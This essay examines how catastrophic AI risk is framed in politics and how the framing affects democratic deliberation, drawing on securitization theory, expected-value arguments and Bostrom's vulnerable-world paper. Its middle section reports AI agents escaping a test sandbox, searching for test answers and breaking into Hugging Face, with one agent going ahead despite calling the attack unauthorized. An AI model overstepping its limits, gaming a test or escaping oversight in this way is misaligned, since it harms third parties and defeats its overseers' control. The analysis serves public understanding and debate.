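# Catastrophic AI Risk as a Political Issue: How It Is Framed and What the Framing Does to Democratic Debate

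## What counts as catastrophic AI risk, a frame and democratic deliberation

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause, or help people to cause, harm on a very large scale, up to and including human extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines dominating humanity, through the mathematician Alan Turing to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treated it systematically in the 2000s. For most of that time it interested few people outside specialist circles, but by 2026 it had become a political issue. That September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), his letter to its chief executive mentioned three researchers at the rival firm Anthropic who had just put the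 chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10%.

Few citizens can check such a figure or inspect the systems it refers to. They learn about the danger from scientists, companies, campaigners and journalists, who can describe the same events in several ways, each implying a different culprit and a different law to pass. Researchers in political communication study this choice of description, which they call framing. Political theorists have tried to work out what people owe one another when they argue about a decision that will bind them all.

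### Existential, catastrophic and systemic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if everyone survived it. Kasirzadeh takes this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord; Bostrom's version is wider and covers all intelligent life that began on Earth. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give bioterrorism, cyberterrorism, state surveillance and autonomous warfare as examples. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a hundred million people, that would be a catastrophe, but almost certainly not an existential one. Existential risks are a minority of catastrophic risks, so a speaker who switches between the two terms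 greatly changes the size of the claim.

Systemic risk is a matter of how harm comes about. It builds up through many interacting harms to institutions and society, with no single decisive event. (The European Union's AI Act uses the phrase differently, for large-scale risks that come with the most capable general-purpose models.)

The best-known account of an AI catastrophe is sudden and rests on two claims formulated by Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals vary independently, so a system could be far cleverer than any human and still pursue a goal that people would find worthless or horrible. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, gather resources and remove obstacles, because these help it achieve that goal. Bostrom combines these claims in his story of a machine that is more capable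 than its makers and has the task of making paper clips. It gets rid of humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable atoms. Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe is a "single decisive event", and Kasirzadeh accordingly calls this the decisive hypothesis.

Kasirzadeh's rival account, the accumulative hypothesis, begins with harms that already exist or are close at hand: unaccountable systems, biased decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and damage to political, economic and environmental stability. None of these threatens humanity alone, but they interact and, over a long period, weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks. Eventually, an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse with no recovery. Kasirzadeh compares this process to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but may together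 cause irreversible harm.

Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the threshold to other work, and without it, it is hard to tell a society heading for collapse from one that is coping, badly but durably, with a run of troubles. The decisive hypothesis is no easier to test, since the event it predicts has no precedent. The distinction still matters politically. A law against biased hiring software helps protect human survival if harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, but not if catastrophe can come only from a superintelligent machine. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, separated the two kinds of concern in a 2023 interview that Kasirzadeh cites. He said that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

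### The dispute over the word "safety"

The same disagreement affects what counts as AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the "Safety Conception", which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many people in the field would probably accept this definition if asked. In practice, the two philosophers argue, researchers and organisations often reserve the label for work on catastrophic harm from future systems and treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. How the label is used influences whom journalists and legislators regard as experts on AI safety, and therefore whose concerns legislative committees hear.

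*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed published research on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two scholarly databases for work up to 1 November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers after screening. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, problems far removed from extinction. Others dealt with attacks that feed models misleading inputs, or with the difficulty of monitoring what a model does. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see three possible harms in tying safety to existential risk. It may exclude researchers who approach safety differently, and it could lead the public to think that safety is only about existential risk. People who doubt the forecasts of extinction may also come to resist safety measures in general.

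Their review is weaker evidence than it seems. Its search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so it was bound to find many papers on ordinary reliability. It also left out online forums and most preprints, where people who worry about extinction do much of their writing. It does show that a large literature on everyday safety exists. There is also a case for the narrow usage, because people who think extinction is a real possibility will want a name for the work of preventing it that doesn't also cover faulty spam filters.

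### Frames, agendas and salience

The American communication scholar Robert Entman gave the most widely used account of framing in a 1993 article in the *Journal of Communication*. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them prominent in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A text need not contain all four, but they depend on one another. Once readers have accepted a cause, some remedies seem natural to them and others irrelevant.

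A framing effect is a change in people's views caused by how an issue is presented. In a classic 1981 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble, compared with 22% when the same programme was described as certain to leave 400 dead. Accounts of AI risk rarely differ only in wording. They stress different facts, like the two television reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally that Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed to students in a 1997 experiment. Students whose report presented the rally as a matter of free speech were more tolerant of it than students whose report presented it as a threat to public order. With such frames, it is hard to tell whether people have responded to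 the emphasis or learned something.

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people and governments attend to, rather than what they think about them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it after studying the 1968 presidential campaign in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where undecided voters ranked issues in nearly the same order as news coverage did. Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they make decisions, such as how to vote. (Entman uses the word differently, for the prominence of a piece of information in a text.) A voter can believe that AI might end humanity and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries. The frame has then succeeded, but the issue has little salience for that voter.

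The three can change independently. Fortune (2026) reported that some AI security experts had expected policymakers not to act until a "Three Mile Island for AI", a counterpart to the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, created enough public pressure. That expectation is about agenda-setting, because an accident can force people to attend to AI without showing them what went wrong, whom to blame or what to do.

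### One break-in, four frames

A possible example of that kind of accident occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards to do so. The models ran as agents, meaning they carried out long chains of actions without a person approving each step. OpenAI meant to keep them inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the wider internet. They got out, searched for answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. The intrusion reached some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public.

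The first public statement presented all this as a security breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, lists the usual details of an unknown attacker, a vulnerability since closed, new credentials and a report to law enforcement. The company could not blame OpenAI because it did not yet know whose agents they were. It advised other defenders to keep a capable AI model ready on their own machines, since the safety filters of commercial models had blocked its attempts to analyse the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility in much the same vocabulary, calling the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident". It promised tighter controls and gave Hugging Face's staff access to its models for defence.

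By 26 August OpenAI had changed its language. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) presents the break-in as a "warning shot" and as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is the loss-of-control frame. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) had already used it, arguing that nobody had asked the model to break in and that the same act by a person would have been a crime. Those who shared this frame still disagreed about the remedy. OpenAI proposed better monitoring, more work on alignment (training models to do what their developers intend) and slower progress "when needed". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted guaranteed human control and welcomed a call for tools to slow the whole industry down. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) reports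 that Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, another campaign group, renewed his demand for an international ban on superintelligence.

Several security specialists saw the incident as an engineering fault. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley compared the agents to a dog told to fetch a ball with the garden gate open. In this account, people had built a test that measured success by the result, relaxed the controls and underestimated what the models would find. OpenAI's own figures support this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble was not running. OpenAI estimates that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the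 break-in. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, told Scientific American that the testing itself was "totally normal" and that the change was in the models' capability.

Critics who blame OpenAI for the fault frame it as corporate negligence. The consumer group Public Citizen and dozens of other organisations asked for an investigation and binding law in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), whose central sentence is "This incident arose from decisions OpenAI made." In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), 29 members of the House of Representatives raised "potential negligence" and demanded hearings and the release of OpenAI's logs. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, went further, arguing that talk of rogue machines is convenient for the company because it removes responsibility and makes the product look unstoppable.

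| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI agents acted against their developer's intentions | Capabilities have outrun alignment and oversight | Companies are building what they cannot yet control | Alignment work, monitoring, a slower pace or a ban |
| Security breach | An intruder reached private data and credentials | Software vulnerabilities and fast automated attacks | The intruder is at fault; the victim responded well | Patches, new credentials, AI tools for defenders |
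| Corporate negligence | A company exposed a third party to harm | OpenAI cut safeguards and missed warning signs | OpenAI is culpable and should answer for it | Investigation, disclosure, binding law |
| Engineering fault | A test spilled over into live systems | Poor test design and weak containment | An avoidable mistake, without malice | Better tests, isolation and monitoring |

In practice, speakers mix these frames. In one letter, Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and invoked human extinction. The Future of Life Institute described a loss of control in its newsletter and also signed Public Citizen's letter about OpenAI's decisions.

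The facts don't settle which frame is right either, though they raise some problems for each. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that the system had followed its instructions. His point about safeguards is strong, because OpenAI found in later tests that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for customers. His point about instructions is weaker, because OpenAI has published reasoning in which one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and kept considering it, while other agents declined to take part. However, most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and Axios described the one outside investigation, by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, as incomplete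 and limited in scope.

The choice of frame matters most for the fourth column of the table. Klonick, a law professor, grants that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, but argues that the existential framing "systematically selects for the wrong regulatory responses". Her example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House unveiled the day after OpenAI's admission. It would require large AI companies to build the means to shut their systems down, a remedy for machines that become too powerful. Klonick would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to third parties, none of which requires anyone to believe that models go rogue. She slightly overstates the contrast, since by her own description the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents. A frame makes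 some remedies easier to think of, but it doesn't determine what lawmakers put in a bill.

The remedies that a frame suggests can include emergency powers. International relations scholars call it securitization when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Whether securitization is good or bad for a democracy depends on what one expects of democratic debate.

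### Democratic deliberation and five tests for it

Democratic deliberation is public decision-making in which the people affected exchange reasons and can change the outcome. A vote without discussion does not qualify, nor does a consultation held after the decision.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas supplied much of the theory of democratic deliberation. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. No such discussion ever takes place, so he also described how a real democracy might approximate it. People identify and define problems in an informal public sphere of media, associations and everyday talk, and parliaments and courts then turn some of these concerns into binding decisions. This process goes wrong when powerful organisations use the public sphere to push their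 own concerns on the public.

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson start from persistent moral disagreement. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) and *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004), they argue that citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons that the others can understand and could accept. The decisions they reach bind everyone for now but stay open to challenge. In this account, people may rely on experts for technical matters if the experts explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, and if citizens have some independent ground for trusting them. A probability of extinction given without an explanation of its basis would not meet these conditions.

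Five tests follow from these theories, each with a question that evidence could answer.

- Breadth of agenda comes from Habermas's public sphere, where anyone may raise a problem. When catastrophe enters a debate, do present harms such as discrimination, fraud and lost work keep their place in news coverage and hearings, or lose it?
- Inclusion comes from his demand for the agreement of all whom a norm might affect. Who testifies, who appears in the press and who drafts the rules, and how far do these people resemble those who will live with the results?
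- Reason-giving is the core of Gutmann and Thompson's theory. Do speakers offer arguments and evidence that an outsider could examine, or only their authority?
- Range of remedies follows from the idea that reasons can change the outcome, which requires more than one possible outcome. How many distinct policies do decision-makers compare, and do they give grounds for dropping the ones they drop?
- Revisability is Gutmann and Thompson's requirement that decisions stay open to challenge. Does a law have a review date or an expiry date, and has anyone managed to change it in the light of new evidence?

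Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young, both critics of deliberative theory, argued in the 1990s that calm, general argument is how educated and confident people speak, and that a debate which admits only this kind of speech will discount what other people say. Testimony from someone who has lost work to an AI system should therefore count as a reason.

The revisability test can support opposing arguments. Klonick warns that a regulatory mechanism is hard to replace once chosen, and gives the example of website cookie notices, which persist although people know that they achieve little. Someone who takes extinction seriously can reply that extinction is the least revisable outcome, and that a public that waits for full agreement may lose the chance to decide anything. The test cannot settle this disagreement without some estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, and a debate could pass all five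 tests and still get that estimate wrong.

### Timeline, 2014 to November 2026

- July 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
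- 1–2 November 2023: governments meet at Bletchley Park, England, for the first AI Safety Summit.
- 1 August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: the governor of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from AI.
- 29 September 2025: the governor of California signs SB 53, a law on transparency at frontier AI companies.
- 22 October 2025: Fortune (2025) reports on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute for a moratorium on superintelligence.
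- June 2026: the Trump administration uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, by Klonick's account.
- July 2026: staff of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter.
- 11 July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- 16 July 2026: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI acknowledges that its models were responsible.
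- 22 July 2026: Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveil the AI Kill Switch Act.
- 26 August 2026: OpenAI publishes its technical report on the incident; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs.
- 10 September 2026: Axios reports Senator Hawley's investigation of OpenAI.
- 3 November 2026: United States midterm elections.

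## Arguments about what catastrophic framing does to democracy

The theory of securitization predates the current alarm about AI. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), a founding text of the Copenhagen School of international relations. Governments treat some dangers as matters of survival and others, no less deadly, as routine. Road accidents, for example, kill more than a million people a year, but few governments have suspended ordinary law to prevent them. According to E-IR's *Conceptualizing Security*, the school attributes this difference to how a community handles a danger rather than to the danger itself.

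### How a claim about survival licenses exceptional measures

Securitization begins when someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that something valued, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence. The speaker argues that ordinary procedures are too slow or too weak to save it, and proposes measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as secrecy, detention without trial or rule by decree. The measures then need the consent of an audience, which may be a parliament, the voters or a small circle of officials, depending on the measures. If the audience refuses, the attempt fails and the issue stays in ordinary politics.

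Buzan and his colleagues leave open whether the threat is real. They generally regard securitization as a failure of normal politics and would rather return issues to ordinary bargaining. The worry for democratic deliberation is that people will not compare remedies if they believe they have no time, and that believing survival is at stake will lead them to accept burdens on others that they would otherwise question.

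In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) apply this worry to existential risk, which both study and think worth studying. They call governments' habit of meeting disasters with emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex", and they expect the fear of extinction to justify more extreme powers than lesser fears have. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Act allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution. Nuclear war is the closest precedent for an extinction risk, and the fear of it left the decision to launch American missiles with the president alone. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which heavier use of emergency provisions was associated with more deaths, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

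This list includes only abuses, so it cannot show how often warnings lead to them, and the disaster study found only a correlation. There are few AI cases so far. The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill that Congress can amend or reject, whatever fears lie behind it. The Trump administration's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 looks closer to an exceptional measure, because export controls are a security power that the executive can use without a vote in Congress.

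In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald argues that securitization theory is too narrow because it considers only the speech of dominant actors, the moment of intervention and the naming of threats. The AI debate supports his criticism. Warnings have come from researchers, companies and campaigners as well as ministers, they have accumulated over years, and the people who give them often promise great benefits too. The absence of a dramatic declaration is therefore poor evidence that nobody has securitized AI. But if the theory is widened, it becomes hard to say what would refute it. Researchers can code documents for securitizing language, but the theory is also about what that language makes possible, so they need to look for exceptional measures as well.

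### Why national security tends to win over the security of humanity

Buzan and Wæver later added the idea of macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than any one state, such as Western civilisation or all of humanity. In *Existential security*, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) proposed humankind as the object of security policy and warned that treating existential threats as matters of national security could make them worse.

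In a longer 2023 study, Sears compared ten attempts to get states to treat something as a threat to all humanity. The cases ranged from the international control of atomic energy in the 1940s through nuclear winter and the ozone hole to biodiversity loss and AI. He found two competing narratives, one that presents the technology itself as the threat and says states must restrain themselves together, and another that presents a rival state as the threat and makes restraint look like surrender.

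The second story has several advantages. The great powers do most of the talking in these debates, and they are also the ones whose agreement counts. Each already has a defence ministry, a budget and a doctrine of deterrence for protecting itself, while humanity has nothing comparable. Once a government believes that a rival may gain a decisive weapon, holding back seems reckless, even if the rival is not racing. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. It refused, and both countries built arsenals.

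National security does not always take priority, since Sears counted the ozone hole, biological weapons and nuclear non-proliferation as at least partial successes for humanity. His explanation of the failures is less informative than it seems, because he defines failure as an insufficient response by states and then attributes it to the great powers' failure to agree, which is nearly the same thing. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations of the failures on nuclear weapons and climate change disparate and ad hoc, and look instead at how warnings about such threats present humanity's time as finite. In the case of the ozone layer, it may have helped that industry could replace the harmful chemicals at a bearable cost, whereas nobody has an equivalent substitute for the most capable AI models.

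Both stories are now told about AI. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, presents superintelligence as a matter of national security in which America must lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that great powers threaten sabotage to deter one another from building destabilising systems. One of its three authors, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, suggests why a safety advocate might adopt the language of national security: Republicans had little interest in regulating a commercial technology but might have more in making a strategic one reliable.

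Leicht, writing early in 2025, thought the drawbacks were too great. A government that holds secret capabilities can tell outside experts that they don't know what they are talking about, and it can avoid public accountability for decisions about risks and benefits by calling them matters of national security. Secrets, defence contracts and budget lines are also hard to undo. He did not think this outcome was inevitable, because private investors were already paying for AI and the governing coalition disliked both public spending and interference with business. The action against Anthropic the following year suggests that these obstacles can be overcome, though it is only one episode.

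In *Existential security*, a critique of Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) give two reasons why warnings that concern all of humanity may still be unsafe for democracy. First, nobody has elected a spokesperson for humanity, so a powerful group may pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Second, measures against a risk, unlike measures against a threat, have no natural end. A threat is a direct and looming cause of harm, and people can tell when it has passed. A risk is a condition that makes some future harm possible, and such conditions never wholly disappear.

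### The expected-value argument, with numbers

Catastrophic risk can also gain political priority without a minister declaring an emergency, through an expected-value calculation that multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Suppose that AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and that some present use of AI will certainly harm one million. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 8,000,000,000, or eight million. Even if each of the million harms were as bad as a death, the uncertain danger would count for eight times as much. If the harms were lost jobs or wrongly refused benefits, the gap would be wider.

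However, governments choose between policies, and a policy seldom removes a risk entirely. A policy that cut the 0.1% risk of extinction by a tenth would save 800,000 lives in expectation, fewer than a programme certain to prevent a million deaths. To match that programme, a policy would have to lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000, which is one million divided by eight billion.

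Counting future generations changes the result. Cremer and Kemp cite Jason Matheny's low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth, and the 10⁵⁴ that Bostrom uses if it spreads through space. Bostrom gives the larger number only a 1% chance of being right, but that still leaves an expected 10⁵² people.

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected loss at a 0.1% risk | Cut in risk worth as much as one million lives |
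|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 8 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| Matheny's future people on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 10 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Bostrom's spacefaring future, at 1% | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁹ | 1 in 10⁴⁶ |

If only people alive today count, whether extinction risk takes priority over present harms depends on whose probability estimate is used. An estimate of one in a million implies 8,000 expected deaths, so the million people harmed today come first. At 10%, a level that the three Anthropic researchers in Senator Hawley's letter exceeded, expected deaths rise to 800 million and far outweigh those present harms. There is no record of past human extinctions to show which estimate is right. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object that surveys of AI scientists collect personal judgements, while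 expected-value reasoning ideally uses observed frequencies, like those of coin flips.

Specialists in existential risk share some of this unease. Beard (2020) reviewed the methods behind published probabilities and found that people in the field often rely on poor applications of a method when better ones exist. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, which includes permanent collapse and tyranny. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report this figure as the chance of extinction.

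If future people count in these numbers, almost any probability above zero is enough to justify action. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In their illustration, a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The chance that he is telling the truth is minute but not zero, so the expected payoff is large enough to justify handing over the wallet. In practice, nobody can tell whether a given policy lowers the risk by one in ten billion or raises it by the same amount, and multiplying by 10¹⁶ magnifies the harm as much as the benefit. Money for alignment research, for example, might make AI systems safer, or it might help companies sell more powerful ones sooner.

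People who fear extinction can answer that their case depends on none of this. If the chance of extinction is several per cent, the danger to the eight billion people now alive is reason enough to act, and the argument becomes an ordinary one about public safety, like those engineers make about dams. That is a good answer to the charge of fanaticism, but it makes the case depend entirely on the probability, so it matters whether citizens can examine where that probability came from. A second objection applies even if the estimate is well founded. Müller and Spielkamp argue that gains elsewhere cannot simply offset the violation of a basic right. Someone whom the police have jailed because of a faulty face match has a claim against the state, and a higher estimate of extinction risk does not weaken that claim.

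### Bostrom's vulnerable world and the democratic reply

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what a large enough danger could justify. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that a nuclear explosion required only glass, metal and a battery. Any student could then have destroyed a city, and among billions of people a few would have wanted to.

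His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states are limited in how well they can prevent crimes by individuals, the world is limited in how well it can solve problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This definition covers catastrophes in general, with extinction as the extreme case.

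Bostrom finds that none of the milder responses works in general. Secrecy fails because others will rediscover the idea, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying. That leaves much stronger global governance and extremely effective preventive policing. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which AI is the means of surveillance rather than the danger. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers at monitoring stations can send a drone or a police unit. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

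Cremer and Kemp regard the paper as an example of what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines a duty to maximise well-being across all future people with the hope of a technologically transformed humanity. On that view, a permanent halt to technology is itself an existential catastrophe, so humanity must keep inventing and must therefore watch everyone. Cremer and Kemp reject both the need to keep inventing and the need for mass surveillance. States have abandoned dangerous technologies before, and a 1976 treaty against hostile modification of the environment, for example, seems to have curtailed research on weather weapons. They also see little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and point out that the organisations best able to build dangerous technology, such as armed forces and very large companies, would often run the surveillance.

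Cremer and Kemp are less fair when they call the Panopticon Bostrom's "preferred solution". He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he says that he discusses almost none of the downsides of surveillance and is not giving an overall verdict. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* closes by offering only a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance, which other reasons may outweigh. The paper's summary for policymakers supports their reading better. It states that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the technology exists. The summary also lists modest measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, but an official who reads nothing else will miss most of Bostrom's reservations.

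They propose putting policies against existential risk before citizens' assemblies and a wider public. They argue that humanity's future belongs to everyone, that diverse groups often judge better than uniform ones, and that voters are unlikely to approve the sacrifice of living people for a speculative gain. The claim about diverse groups is the most contested. It draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem cannot support such conclusions about real groups. Public approval also protects only people who have a vote. A majority could still accept surveillance that fell mainly on a minority, and one country's voters could approve a risk to everyone else.

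Bostrom and his critics Cremer and Kemp disagree about how to handle conflicts between preventing a danger and protecting a freedom. Bostrom asks what would be enough to prevent the worst outcome and leaves for later the question of whether preventing it would justify the loss of freedom. Cremer and Kemp hold that weighing the danger against the freedom is the actual decision, and that experts who publish what prevention would require without doing that weighing have already influenced the decision.

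### Nordmann on "if" and "then"

A warning can distort debate even when nobody mentions probabilities or emergencies. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made this objection in *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007), when ethicists were debating nanotechnology and human enhancement. In his account, a speaker says that if people could one day do something, certain consequences would follow, and society must prepare for them now. As the listeners discuss the consequences, they lose sight of the "if" and come to treat a merely conceivable future as though it were on its way. Nordmann thought this wasteful because ethical concern is scarce and technologies already in development need it.

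Müller and Spielkamp find the same shift in discussions of superintelligence, where speculation that it will arrive becomes an assumption that limits every other choice. People then ask how to align the coming system instead of which AI systems they want. They argue that the arrival of superintelligence should be treated as one of the outcomes that policy might promote or avoid. Cremer and Kemp give a concrete example in Ord's book *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the largest contributor to existential risk this century and, by their account, recommends research on aligned AI over delay, a halt or democratic control.

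The objection counts against those who treat superintelligence as inevitable, whether they welcome or dread it, but it has little force against campaigners for an international ban, who clearly think that people can choose not to build it. Planning for something that might not happen is also not a mistake in itself, since cities practise for floods that may never come. Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied to this line of criticism in 2008 that thinking about distant possibilities can help people protect what they most value.

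The gap between "if" and "then" has also narrowed since Nordmann wrote in 2007. In July 2026, AI agents left their test environment and attacked an outside company, which had been only hypothetical when he wrote. A break-in is still very far from human extinction, and a speaker who argues from one to the other should explain the steps in between.

### The distraction claim

Nordmann's remark about scarce concern leads to the most common complaint against catastrophic framing, the distraction claim, according to which attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as an explicit argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. One premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

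- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders write laws for possible future systems.

The other premise is that if these things happen, talk of catastrophic risk distracts from real harms AI causes now. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

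Swoboda and colleagues dispute both claims. Investment did soar, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and that the fear came after the investment. Executives in other industries influenced policy long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and tobacco and energy companies used that influence to play risks down. Politicians also kept dealing with present harms. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm, but signed several bills on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues add that attention is not always fixed, and that worrying about extinction can lead people to look at other dangers too. They concede that some distraction is possible, since a regulator worried about extinction might see no use in making companies clean their training data to reduce bias.

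Their reply is strong against the claim that concern for present harms has collapsed, but weaker against more careful versions of that claim. Attention to discrimination by AI could grow every year and still be less than it would have been without the talk of extinction, and a list of laws cannot show that difference. The Californian example is also dated, because the same governor signed SB 53, a law for frontier AI companies, in 2025. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. This affiliation is relevant to readers but is no reason to dismiss the argument.

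How much catastrophic risk distracts from other AI issues may depend on which resource they compete for. Public interest can expand, but a legislative committee's calendar and a foundation's budget cannot expand much in a given year. Müller and Spielkamp report that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That money didn't go to investigating biased welfare software, but it might not have gone there anyway, since a donor who gives to prevent extinction might otherwise have paid for malaria nets.

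Müller and Spielkamp also argue, though the reconstruction leaves this out, that a person who ranks causes by expected value and counts enormous future populations can never put a present harm first, however bad it gets. Distraction would then follow from the person's moral theory, even if no executive intended it. This applies to strict followers of that method, but not to people who warn of catastrophe because they fear for those now alive. How many people belong to each group is an empirical question. So is the effect of such warnings on ordinary readers, which researchers have tested in experiments.

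### The democratic case for warning people

These criticisms concern the harm a warning may do, but silence can also do harm. If a small group of scientists has good reason to believe that a technology could kill most of humanity and decides not to alarm anyone, development may continue, or officials may restrict it on some pretext. Either way, the scientists and officials have made a choice on behalf of everyone else. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, secrecy means that the government closes physics departments and cannot publicly explain why. The Manhattan Project was also secret, and after the war many of its scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy found that they could no longer influence the decisions. Such secrecy is hard to defend under a theory of democracy that requires those in power to give reasons, because it withholds the most important one.

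This argument supports disclosing the risk, but many campaigners go further than that. It does not justify exaggerating, hiding how a probability was estimated, or repeating one danger so often that others get no attention.

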